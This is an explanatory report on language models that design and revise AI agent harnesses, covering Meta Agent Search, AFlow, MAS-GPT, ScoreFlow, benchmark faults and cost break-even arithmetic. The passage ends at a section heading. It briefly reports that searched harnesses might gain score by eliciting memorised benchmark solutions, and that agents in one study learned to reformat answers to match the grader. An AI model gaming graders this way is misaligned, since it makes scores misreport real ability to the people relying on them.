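# How language models design and improve AI agents

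## What an agent harness is and how a model can write one

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a command line, and carries out a task over several steps. The model only turns text into more text. The code around it handles everything else, from the starting instructions to the rule that ends a run. Recent papers call this code the harness, and older papers call it the scaffold. Engineers write most harnesses, including those in products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. But since 2024, researchers have used language models to write, test and revise harnesses, and some agents now rewrite the code they run on.

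*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes changing the harness from retraining the model, which changes its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Changing the harness is usually faster and easier to undo. Work on harness design mostly keeps the model frozen (its weights don't change), so any gain in score has to come from the code around it.

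### From one model call to an agent

A single call to a language model takes in a list of messages and returns a reply. Asked why a program crashes, the model can guess, but it cannot open the program or run it. Turning the call into an agent takes surprisingly little. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, began an experiment in harness revision from a working agent of 49 lines of Python. In outline, the file does this:

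```
history = [instructions, task]
repeat:
    reply = model(history, tools = [bash])
    add reply to history
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    run each command in the container
    add each output to history
```

The instructions, called the system prompt, are a few sentences long. They tell the model that it is working on its own inside a Linux container (an isolated environment with its own files). They also tell it to run commands with the bash tool, not to look up the answer, and to finish with a message containing no tool call. The file also describes the tool, whose only argument is the command to run. When a reply contains a command, the code runs it and appends the normal output, any error output and the exit code to the history as one piece of text. Then it sends the whole history to the model again.

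The model retains nothing between calls, so that history is the agent's only memory, and the code has to resend all of it each time. The run ends at the first reply without a tool call, whether or not the model has delivered anything.

Xu gave the starting harness, called the seed, no limits on output length, no time limits on commands, no way to shorten a long history, and no way to recover from errors. For example, if a command prints an enormous file, the seed appends all of it to the history, the next request exceeds the model's input limit, and the run aborts.

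*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a fuller harness into four parts. One manages the history and other stored state, one controls the loop, one translates the model's output into actions, and one checks the work before the agent stops. The seed has rudimentary forms of the first three but no final check.

Such a file is a short program in a common language, and language models write short programs well. The system prompt is a string, the tool description is a small data structure, and the loop is about twenty lines of code, so a model can change any of them by editing text. A model that writes an agent in this sense writes a program that calls a model, quite possibly the same one, and produces no new weights. This report uses "designer" for the model or agent that writes the program, although individual papers use "meta agent", "proposer" or "optimizer".

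### One model, different scores

Terminal-Bench provides evidence that the harness can make a large difference. It is a benchmark (a fixed set of graded tasks) in which agents work at a Linux command line. Its builders wanted a neutral way to compare models, so they wrote a simple harness named Terminus. According to the Terminal-Bench launch post, Terminus's only tool is a terminal window to which the model sends keystrokes. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page from a data company that contributed to the benchmark, lists each of seven models both in its maker's harness and in Terminus 2.

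| Model | Maker's harness | Score in maker's harness | Score in Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Codex CLI | 66.1% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex CLI | 77.3% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex CLI | 79.1% | 68.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 58.5% | 51.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 70.1% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini CLI | 56.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 67.1% | 70.7% |

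The gap ranges from 29 points for GPT-5.4 mini to slightly below zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores nearly the same in both harnesses, while the newer GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2. These figures cannot distinguish a good harness from one that happens to fit its model. The three largest gaps are all for OpenAI models, which may be poorly suited to sending keystrokes to a terminal.

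Shah and Kathrotia report that how a model typically fails depends more on the production harness it runs in than on its model family. The same model quits before testing its work in one harness, but repeats a failed command or exceeds its input limit in another. The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it uses per solved task can also differ tenfold between harnesses. They give a rule of thumb for telling whether the harness caused a failure. The harness is at fault if the model's reasoning identifies the right fix, but the editing tool rejects the format of the patch or the loop exits before the tests run. If every tool works and the model still gets the logic wrong on every retry, new harness code is unlikely to help.

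### Propose, test, store, repeat

Once a model can write harnesses and a benchmark can grade them, improving an agent becomes a search problem. Most systems in this literature use the same loop. The designer writes a candidate, which is one version of a harness. An outer program runs the candidate on a set of tasks with the frozen model, and a grader scores the results. The program stores the candidate's code and score in an archive. The designer then reads part of the archive and writes the next candidate, often by modifying a stored candidate (the parent) to make a new one (the child).

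Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, whose own system is a fixed designer that searches for new agents in code, set out three choices that anyone building such a loop has to make: the search space, the search algorithm and the evaluation function. Shah and Kathrotia write the problem as an optimisation, which in simplified form is

max over h in H of E[ R(x, τ) ]

Here *h* is a harness, and *H*, the search space, is the set of all harnesses the method can express. A task *x* is drawn from a distribution of tasks, *τ* is the record of what happens when the frozen model attempts *x* inside *h*, and *R* is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. E[...] is the average success rate. Shah and Kathrotia add two constraints. Average token use must stay within a budget, and a new harness must run properly and do no worse than the old one on validation tasks that the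 designer did not work from.

*R* and the constraints make up the evaluation function. Hu and colleagues note that it can cover cost, speed or safety as well as success. In practice nobody can compute the average over all tasks, so every system makes a noisy estimate from a limited sample.

The search algorithm determines which earlier candidates from *H* the designer builds on, what the designer gets to read, and which new candidates are kept. A loop that always modifies the current best candidate can get stuck on a design that no small edit improves, while one that keeps trying unusual new designs may spend most of its budget on failures.

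Search spaces differ most in how much of the agent the search can change. Promptbreeder is an early example of the narrowest kind. As Hu and colleagues describe it, Promptbreeder uses a language model to repeatedly generate variants of an agent's prompts and selects among them by accuracy on validation data, without changing the workflow around the prompts. Applied to Xu's seed, this kind of search could rewrite the system prompt to recommend commands with short outputs, but it could not make the harness truncate long outputs, because that requires changing the code.

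A wider search space represents the agent as a graph, where nodes are model calls and connections carry the output of one call to the next. A search over graphs can find a design in which a second call criticises the first call's answer. But it can use only the node and connection types that the graph format provides, and these usually can't express a change to how a tool trims its output.

Hu and colleagues argue for searching over agents written in code. Python is Turing complete, which means it can express any computation, so in theory the search space contains every possible combination of prompts, tools and workflow. They add that, in practice, people can read and debug the result, the designer can build on existing libraries, and language models have been trained on a lot of code but on few examples of any graph format invented for one project.

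The practical reasons matter more than the theoretical one, because a good harness can exist somewhere in an unlimited space without a search finding it in a hundred attempts. The space is also never quite unlimited. Hu and colleagues supply a small framework with basic functions, since building everything from scratch would be inefficient, and Xu prevents the designer from changing the interface that calls the model and runs commands. Other systems restrict edits to particular components. Shah and Kathrotia, discussing whether a system may also edit its own optimizer, observe that a narrower scope keeps the search predictable.

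### Why testing replaced proof

Programs that modify themselves are much older than language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could alter and try out. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the outputs and removed unproductive rules by hand. EURISKO could propose changes but could not reliably evaluate them on its own.

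Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, went to the other extreme in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any of its own code. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change raises its expected utility, which is roughly the total reward it can expect in future. If the premises of the proof are true, this rule prevents harmful changes.

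A proof that shortening command outputs will help an agent would need, as premises, formal descriptions of how a network with billions of weights responds to shortened text and of the tasks people will bring to the agent. Nobody has either description, and a stronger theorem prover would not supply them. The same edit may also help with one task and hurt with another, in which case its value depends on the mix of tasks, and no proof can establish that mix in advance. Running the old and new versions on the same tasks avoids these problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses benchmark scores where that design required proofs.

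The change removes the guarantee. A score measures performance on a sample of tasks, and a search through many candidates will find some that scored well by luck or because they fit that sample and little else. The quality of the benchmark therefore limits what the loop can find.

### The benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, an agent receives a real bug report or feature request and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to change the code. It does not see the tests that grade it. Some of those tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that nothing else has broken. The agent gets credit only if all of them pass. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark, explains in its guide *SWE-bench Verified* that it deletes the later history of each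 project because a model could otherwise look up the human solution there.

OpenAI assembled this set in 2024 with the help of software engineers who screened out faulty problems. In February 2026 it announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, partly because of problems with the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in 59.4% of them, which is about one in six problems in the whole benchmark. In one case the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

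The other reason was contamination, meaning that the problems had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions, and Gemini did so from little more than a task's identifier. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

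These faults distort comparisons of harnesses less than comparisons of models, because when both harnesses run the same frozen model, whatever it memorised is available to both. But memorised solutions and impossible tasks leave fewer problems on which a better harness can improve the score, and a candidate harness might gain by prompting the model in a way that elicits memorised solutions.

Polyglot, which comes from the coding tool Aider, has smaller tasks. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes the benchmark as 225 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, taken from the hardest on Exercism, a site that teaches programming. If the model's first attempt at an exercise fails the unit tests, it gets the test results and a second attempt, so the score also reflects its ability to correct mistakes.

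Terminal-Bench covers more varied work. Each task comes with an instruction, its own container, a human-verified solution, and tests to check the agent's solution. One early task was to build the Linux kernel from source. Another was to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. The data file for that task did not use the usual unit, and the agent fitted the peaks in the wrong place and accepted nonsensical numbers.

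Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Some had depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and some had instructions that contradicted their tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher on the new version, but Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the ranking of 19 agents stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958.

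Terminal-Bench 2.1 is now archived, with a top score of 87.4%. Terminal-Bench 3.0 replaced it with 74 harder tasks, and the best agents solved about 34% of them at release. Version 4.0 dropped eight of those tasks and repaired 19. On version 4.1, the leading agent in Snorkel AI's listing reaches 71.2%. A Terminal-Bench score therefore means little without its version number, and measuring the gain from a new harness requires comparing it with an old harness on the same version.

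## A fixed designer that searches for new agents in code

Meta Agent Search, which Hu and colleagues built in 2024, is a simple version of the propose-and-test loop. A language model writes a complete agent as a Python function, an outer program scores it, and the model reads an archive of everything it has written so far before writing another. The designer is fixed, meaning that the same model works under the same instructions in every iteration and only the archive grows. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper later compared its self-editing agents with a fixed designer. Later papers often use Meta Agent Search as a baseline and call it ADAS, after the title of the 2024 paper, *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*.

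### How Meta Agent Search works

The designer doesn't start from an empty file. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of under 100 lines that sends prompts to a model, asks for replies with named fields, and labels each piece of information with the module that produced it. The designer only has to write one function, called "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer. The simplest useful example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In outline, it looks like this:

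```
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
    thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo], 'Think step by step.')
    return answer
```

A more elaborate agent creates several modules with different roles and uses loops and conditions to pass outputs between them. The tasks are single questions and most of the agents have no tools, so a "forward" function is usually closer to a fixed workflow than to a command-line agent, in which the model chooses each next step.

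The archive begins with hand-made agents and their scores. These include plain chain of thought and self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and combines the answers, typically by majority vote. In Self-Refine, a critic comments on an answer and the model revises it up to five times. In LLM Debate, models with different roles argue over the answer. Each iteration of the search then has four steps.

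1. The designer receives a description of the task, the framework code, examples of common coding mistakes, and the archive. The prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" and suggests drawing on academic papers, including ones from other fields. The designer replies with its reasoning, a name and the code.
2. The designer reviews its own proposal twice. In the first review it compares the design with the archive, replaces it if it isn't novel, and looks for bugs and improvements. In the second it checks the code again against the list of common mistakes.
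3. The program runs the agent on validation questions. If the code crashes, the designer gets the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive.

No rule picks a parent or removes weak designs, so the designer chooses what to build on. But it receives only an overall score for each agent, not which questions the agent got wrong or why. Hu and colleagues call this evaluation expensive and say it misses a lot of information. They suggest letting the designer analyse detailed logs.

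The designer also has no tools of its own. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) calls the method "single-shot" and "non-agentic" because one prompt produces an entire agent.

### One discovered agent

Hu and colleagues first tried the method on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They used only puzzles with grids of up to five by five cells, with 20 for validation and 60 for testing. The agents had to write code for the rule, and the framework included a tool that runs this code on the example grids and reports which ones it gets right.

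The designer was GPT-4o, which the paper calls GPT-4, and the agents ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The best agent from 25 iterations, which the designer named the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent", samples five candidate programs and discards any that solve none of the examples. Four model calls then comment on each remaining program, one acting as a human reviewer and three as experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity. Three more calls revise each program in turn, using the comments and the program's results on the examples. A last call reads the three programs that solve the most examples and writes the final one. Each puzzle takes up to 41 model calls.

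The parts of this design came from earlier iterations. Iteration 3 produced the outline, in which the agent generates several answers by chain of thought, refines them and combines the best. Diverse feedback appeared in iteration 5, expert evaluation of particular traits in iteration 11 and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. These three ideas did not score well when they first appeared, but the later agent combined them.

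Hu and colleagues credit the agent's success to its sophisticated feedback mechanism, but the code they print scrambles the feedback. To avoid repetition, it splits the reviewers' comments into words and puts the words into a Python set, which removes duplicates but also loses the word order before the comments reach the refining call. Since the agent still performed best, the expert reviewers may matter less than the simple step of running each program on the examples and keeping the ones that work.

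The agent solved 13.7% of the test puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made agent, a difference of about three puzzles out of 60. Hu and colleagues also scored every discovered agent on the test set and picked the three most accurate. This favours agents that got lucky on those puzzles, so the ARC result is weak evidence.

### Results and transfer in 2024

The other experiments ran 30 iterations per benchmark and used larger test sets. DROP tests reading comprehension and is scored by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. MGSM has grade-school math problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

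| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Prompt optimisation | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty starting archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The gains on DROP and MGSM are well outside the margins of error. The gains on MMLU and GPQA are three or four points, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge for many MMLU and GPQA questions, which no workflow of this kind can supply. On DROP and MGSM, it had the knowledge but made mistakes that a better workflow can reduce.

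The prompt optimisation column shows results for OPRO, which uses a language model to improve only the wording of a prompt. Its lower scores, especially on DROP and MGSM, support the argument for searching over code. The last column shows results for the search without any hand-made agents to start from. It did worse on three benchmarks but, puzzlingly, 14 points better on math. Hu and colleagues guess that without familiar patterns, the search produced more varied designs.

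The three best MGSM agents were also tested on other benchmarks without further search. On two other math benchmarks, the best of them beat the best hand-made agent, scoring 69.5% against 43.6% on GSM8K and 31.2% against 18.0% on GSM-Hard. Both are similar to the original task, since MGSM consists of translated GSM8K problems and GSM-Hard is GSM8K with larger numbers. Outside math, the best transferred agent scored 71.9 against 65.8 on DROP, but it was only about a point ahead on MMLU and nearly two points behind on GPQA.

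The best ARC agent changed when the agents were run on other models. The Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent, the best with GPT-3.5, did slightly worse than Self-Refine on both Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent that came third with GPT-3.5 beat Self-Refine by 48.3% to 39.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 37.0% to 23.0% on GPT-4o. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 needs elaborate feedback because it evaluates answers poorly, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement. Later studies test generalization more strictly.

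### Whether the designer learns from its archive

The best score on ARC could rise steadily because the designer learns from earlier agents, or just because it keeps making independent attempts. To distinguish between these explanations, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, varied which agents the designer sees. In the "cumulative" version, it sees every earlier agent, as in the original method. In the "parallel" version, it sees only the seven hand-made agents, not its own designs. In the "evolutionary" version, it sees the seven best agents so far.

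They kept GPT-4o as the designer and GPT-3.5 inside the agents, and again ran 30 iterations. In each run, they took the agent with the highest training score and tested it on new questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Benchmark | Best hand-made agent | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
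| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The original, cumulative method beat the hand-made agents on average, but it did worse than the parallel version, which ignores earlier discoveries. Math accounts for nearly three quarters of the gap between the two averages, and the differences on the other benchmarks are small given only three runs on at most 200 test questions per benchmark. There is no sign here that a long archive helps, though this isn't enough evidence to say that it always hurts. The designs in the parallel version don't build on one another, so its gain of seven points over the hand-made agents came from writing 30 designs and keeping the best one.

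Showing the designer only good agents, as the evolutionary version does, raised the quality of a typical design. Its 15 best agents averaged 53.1 on the training questions, compared with 51.2 in the parallel version and 44.0 in the cumulative version. But its best agent scored only slightly higher than the parallel version's (60.3 against 60.0). The demand for novelty may explain the poor cumulative result. If each design has to differ from everything in a growing archive, the designer may have to move further and further from designs that work.

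Thirty mediocre agents could still be useful together if each solved different questions, because a user could then send each question to the most suitable one. To check this, El and colleagues listed each agent's scores on the training questions as a vector and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of agents:

similarity(i, j) = (s_i · s_j) / (|s_i| |s_j|)

The similarity score is 1 if two agents solve exactly the same questions and 0 if they have none in common. The designed agents often behaved alike, most of all in the evolutionary version and least in the cumulative version.

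El and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is biased and makes weak agents look diverse. Two independent agents that each solve a random 80% of the questions have a similarity of about 0.8, while two that each solve a random 30% have a similarity of about 0.3. A second measure, which counts the questions on which two agents differ, gave similar trends.

They also report that for 94% to 96% of questions, at least one of the 90 agents from three runs found the answer. This doesn't show that the agents complement each other, because 90 random guesses on a question with four options would almost certainly include the right one.

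### When a designed agent pays for itself

A search costs money before the agent answers any real question. A run of Hu and colleagues' search cost about $500 on ARC and about $300 on the other benchmarks, mostly to run the candidate agents. The agents the search finds also tend to make more model calls per question than hand-made ones. El and colleagues therefore ask how many questions a designed agent has to answer before its cost per correct answer, including the search, falls below a hand-made agent's.

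Let C0 be the cost of the search. Let c0 and c1 be the costs per question of the hand-made and the designed agent, and a0 and a1 the shares of questions they answer correctly. Over n questions, the designed agent costs C0 + n·c1 in total and gives n·a1 correct answers. The hand-made agent costs c0/a0 per correct answer, however many questions it gets. The designed agent is cheaper when

(C0 + n·c1) / (n·a1) < c0/a0

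Multiplying both sides by n·a1 and collecting the terms with n gives

C0 < n·(a1·c0/a0 − c1)

so that, if the bracket is positive,

n > C0 / (a1·c0/a0 − c1)

The first term in the bracket, a1·c0/a0, is the cost of getting as many correct answers from the hand-made agent as the designed agent gives per question. Subtracting c1 leaves the saving per question. If the saving is zero or negative, no number of questions will recover the cost of the search.

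In an invented example, a search costs $300 and raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. The hand-made agent costs 1 cent per question and the designed agent 1.1 cents. The designed agent averages 0.75 correct answers per question, which would cost 1.25 cents with the hand-made agent. It therefore saves 0.15 cents per question, and the search pays off after 200,000 questions. If the designed agent cost 1.3 cents per question, the search would never pay off, even though the agent is 15 points more accurate.

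In the experiments by El and colleagues, agents from the parallel version broke even at about 15,000 questions on both DROP and MMLU. On MGSM and GPQA, and with the other two versions, the designed agents never became cheaper per correct answer. On MGSM, accuracy in the parallel version rose by about a third, from 38.4% to 51.8%, so the extra calls must have raised the cost per question by more than that.

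Cheaper models don't necessarily move the break-even point. If every price falls by half, C0, c0 and c1 all halve and the break-even point stays the same. It moves if the search becomes cheaper relative to use, for example because it needs fewer candidates or validation questions.

Cost per correct answer is also not always the right measure. El and colleagues note that it suits tasks where someone can cheaply recognise a wrong answer and try again. Where mistakes are expensive or hard to detect, a user may be willing to pay more per correct answer to get fewer wrong ones.

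### AFlow's tree search

The best-known alternative to Meta Agent Search keeps the fixed designer but changes how it uses past attempts. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AFlow* that a designer loses information when its prompt contains a growing list of old designs. AFlow instead arranges the designs in a tree and shows the designer the history of the design it is about to change.

AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in programs that play board games. Each node of the tree in those programs is a position, and the program estimates its value partly by playing trial games. In AFlow, each node is a complete workflow, and AFlow estimates its value by running it on validation questions.

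The search starts from a nearly blank workflow. In each round the program picks a parent from among the best workflows so far and the initial one, with probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))

Here *n* is the number of workflows to choose from, *s_i* is the score of workflow *i*, and *s_max* is the highest score. The first term gives every workflow an equal minimum chance, and the second favours high scores. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. If four workflows score 90, 88, 85 and 80, in percentage points, the program picks them with probabilities of about 55%, 27%, 12% and 6%. It mostly builds on the highest-scoring workflow, but it can return to the starting one if further changes to the leader don't improve the score.

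The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reads the chosen workflow, all the changes it has already tried on that workflow and their results, and logs of predicted and expected answers. It makes one change to the workflow. The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and records whether the change helped. The search lasts up to 20 rounds but ends early if the leading workflows stop improving.

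AFlow also searches a smaller space than Meta Agent Search. The designer changes only the prompts and the code that connects the model calls, while the model, its temperature (which controls the randomness of its output) and the output format stay fixed. The designer can use ready-made "operators" for common steps such as reviewing an answer, taking a vote, or writing and running a program.

On GSM8K, the designer added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 it tried a review step that changed answers without reasoning about them, and accuracy fell. Accuracy fell again in round 14, when a step that rephrased each problem overemphasized the word "discount". The tree let the designer return to a better workflow after each failure.

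With GPT-4o mini inside the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks of question answering, coding and math. The best hand-made method, self-consistency, averaged 76.0. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 that GPT-4o mini scored with a single direct call. Much of AFlow's lead came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where it scored 83.4 against 73.6 for the best hand-made methods. AFlow's best workflow for MBPP writes three solutions, picks one by a vote, runs it on a test, and repairs it if it fails. The hand-made methods were prompting schemes that ran no code, so some of the gain probably comes from giving AFlow a test operator and not from the search.

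Workflows transferred fairly well between models. The one AFlow found for GPT-4o mini on the coding benchmark HumanEval also beat every hand-made method on DeepSeek-V2.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% on GPT-4o mini, below the 91.6% that plain self-consistency scored.

AFlow can also be cheap to run. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) puts the cost of one search at about $44, which would lower the break-even point in the invented example above from 200,000 questions to about 29,000.

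### Later tests with stronger models

Self-consistency is a hard baseline to beat because it uses extra model calls in the simplest possible way. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared automatic design methods with self-consistency, taking a majority vote over five answers, on newer models and harder tasks. The table shows their results with GPT-5, and the costs include the search.

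| Benchmark | Majority vote of five | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.4%, $46 | 85.2%, $832 | 84.1%, $275 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (math part) | 33.9%, $116 | 34.6%, $847 | 32.7%, $785 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 57.1%, $286 | 27.2%, $125 | 39.1%, $998 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research in documents) | 83.9%, $67 | 67.6%, $650 | 75.8%, $190 |

Meta Agent Search came out ahead only on the math questions, by less than a point and at seven times the cost. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because Jwalapuram and colleagues saved money by cutting its search with GPT-5 from 30 iterations to between 5 and 15 on the last three benchmarks. On GPQA, where they tracked the search over several runs, accuracy often peaked early and then fell. This fits the finding by El and colleagues that the designer gains little from its own history.

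Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined 14 final workflows from AFlow. Seven just ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is self-consistency. Four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote.

Better workflows can exist. The same researchers built a task in which an agent reads tables of share prices and works out which of several investors could have reached a profit target first, and they wrote a workflow for it by hand. One model call extracts the structure of the problem, others look up prices and do the calculations for each investor separately, and ordinary Python code compares the results. With GPT-5 this workflow scored 96.5%, against 57.0% for the majority vote, 56.9% for AFlow and 20.2% for Meta Agent Search. Meta Agent Search could have produced the same workflow, since it is Python code that calls a model, but did not find it in ten iterations.

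Ebrahimi, Islam and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *GRAFT*, using Qwen3.5-35B both as the designer and inside the agents. Over six sets of tasks, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.1% and AFlow 71.5%, while the best hand-made agent averaged 55.6%. But the hand-made agents all scored below 13% on MGSM, although the same model did well on harder tasks, so weak math was probably not the cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute their own method's large gain on MGSM partly to agents that learned to convert answers into the type the grader expected. Without MGSM, the averages are 72.4% for Meta Agent Search, 67.4% for AFlow and 64.4% for the best hand-made agent. Meta Agent Search therefore keeps a real lead over the hand-made agents, most of it from ARC.

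The choice of designer also made a large difference. On CRUXEval-I, where a model must find the input that makes a program produce a given output, agents that Qwen3.5-35B designed through Meta Agent Search scored 51.6%. With gpt-oss-120b as the designer and the same model inside the agents, they scored 24.2%, below the 33.6% of plain chain of thought.

Hu and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search only on single questions and left multi-step tasks to future work. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* adapted it and AFlow to agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings, but the two methods brought little improvement. On one task that involves exploring a space to answer questions, Meta Agent Search failed to improve on its starting agent in 20 iterations, and AFlow used eight of its 19 iterations to adjust how the agent combined its answers. *ADIAS* (2026), a newer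 design method for interactive tasks, outperformed hand-made agents and earlier automated methods on five benchmarks. One of the methods it beat, SkillOpt, edits only a text document of skills and made little progress on the household tasks of ALFWorld because it could not add components such as a memory.

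## Agents designed or altered for a single task

A search like Meta Agent Search produces one agent for a whole benchmark. Other systems skip most or all of the search and produce a design when a request arrives. In some, a model trained to design agents writes the whole agent. In others, an agent already working on the task adds tools or instructions to its own harness, or creates other agents to help.

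### Designers trained to write an agent for each question

Designing an agent in one attempt is hard for a model that hasn't been trained to do it. *MAS-GPT* (Ye, Tang et al., 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could not write an effective multi-agent system for a given question. A multi-agent system here is a Python function much like those in Meta Agent Search, and each "agent" is a model call with its own prompt.

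To teach the model this task, Ye and colleagues collected questions with checkable answers from five benchmarks, along with more than 40 existing or hand-made systems, including LLM Debate and Self-Refine. They then built the training data in four steps.

1. They ran every system on every question, with Llama-3-70B inside the agents, and marked each answer right or wrong.
2. They grouped similar questions and assigned each group the one system that solved the most questions in it.
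3. A language model adapted that system to each question, for example by removing a biology expert from a physics question, and wrote a short explanation of why the design fits.
4. They tested the adapted system and kept it only if it did at least as well as the original.

This gave 11,442 pairs of questions and systems, with 7,580 different systems. The model trained on these pairs, MAS-GPT, answers a new question with an explanation and a runnable function. When Ye and colleagues replaced the grouping step with a random choice among the systems that had solved each question, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 68.7% to 60.3%. They think pairing similar questions with different systems leaves the model without a clear pattern to learn.

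They compared MAS-GPT with ten other methods, most of them hand-made. The table shows average scores.

| Model inside the agents | Single call | Best other method | MAS-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (8 benchmarks) | 59.8 | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (5 benchmarks) | 67.8 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (5 benchmarks) | 72.6 | 74.3 | 74.5 |

About half of MAS-GPT's lead with Llama comes from GSM-Hard, the math benchmark with large numbers. The lead almost disappears with Qwen2.5-72B. The training data came from runs with Llama, so the designs may suit that model best. MAS-GPT raised the score of the reasoning model o1-preview on the AIME 2024 math competition by 13 points, but that is only four of the 30 problems.

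Unlike MAS-GPT, which learns only from systems that gave a correct answer, *ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. Its designer, the small model Llama-3.1-8B, writes eight workflows for each training problem, using ready-made operators like those in AFlow. GPT-4o mini runs the workflows, and any two with different scores form a training pair. Training makes the designer more likely to write the better workflow of each pair and less likely to write the worse one. This is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on comparisons.

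The scores are noisy, so a small difference between two workflows may be luck. ScoreFlow therefore picks a pair for training with a probability proportional to (s_w − s_l)³, where s_w and s_l are the scores of the better and the worse workflow. A pair that scored 1 and 0 is 27 times as likely to be picked as a pair that scored 2/3 and 1/3. The scores also enter the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

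L = −E[ log σ( s_w · r_w − (1 − s_l) · r_l ) ]

Here r_w and r_l measure how much more likely the designer is than a reference copy of itself to write each workflow, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A better workflow has less influence if it scored 0.4 than if it scored 1, and a worse workflow has the most influence if it scored 0.

With GPT-4o mini inside the workflows, ScoreFlow averaged 85.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 80.6 for AFlow and 77.3 for self-consistency, the best hand-made method. The comparison with AFlow is more informative, because AFlow can also use operators that run code. ScoreFlow scored 64.4 on MATH, and much of its gain there came from learning from failures. When Wang and colleagues trained the designer only to imitate good workflows, it scored 54.8, slightly below AFlow's 55.8. They used a fifth of each benchmark for training and the rest for testing,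 so the designer was trained on the same kind of problems it was tested on.

### A small designer for stronger models

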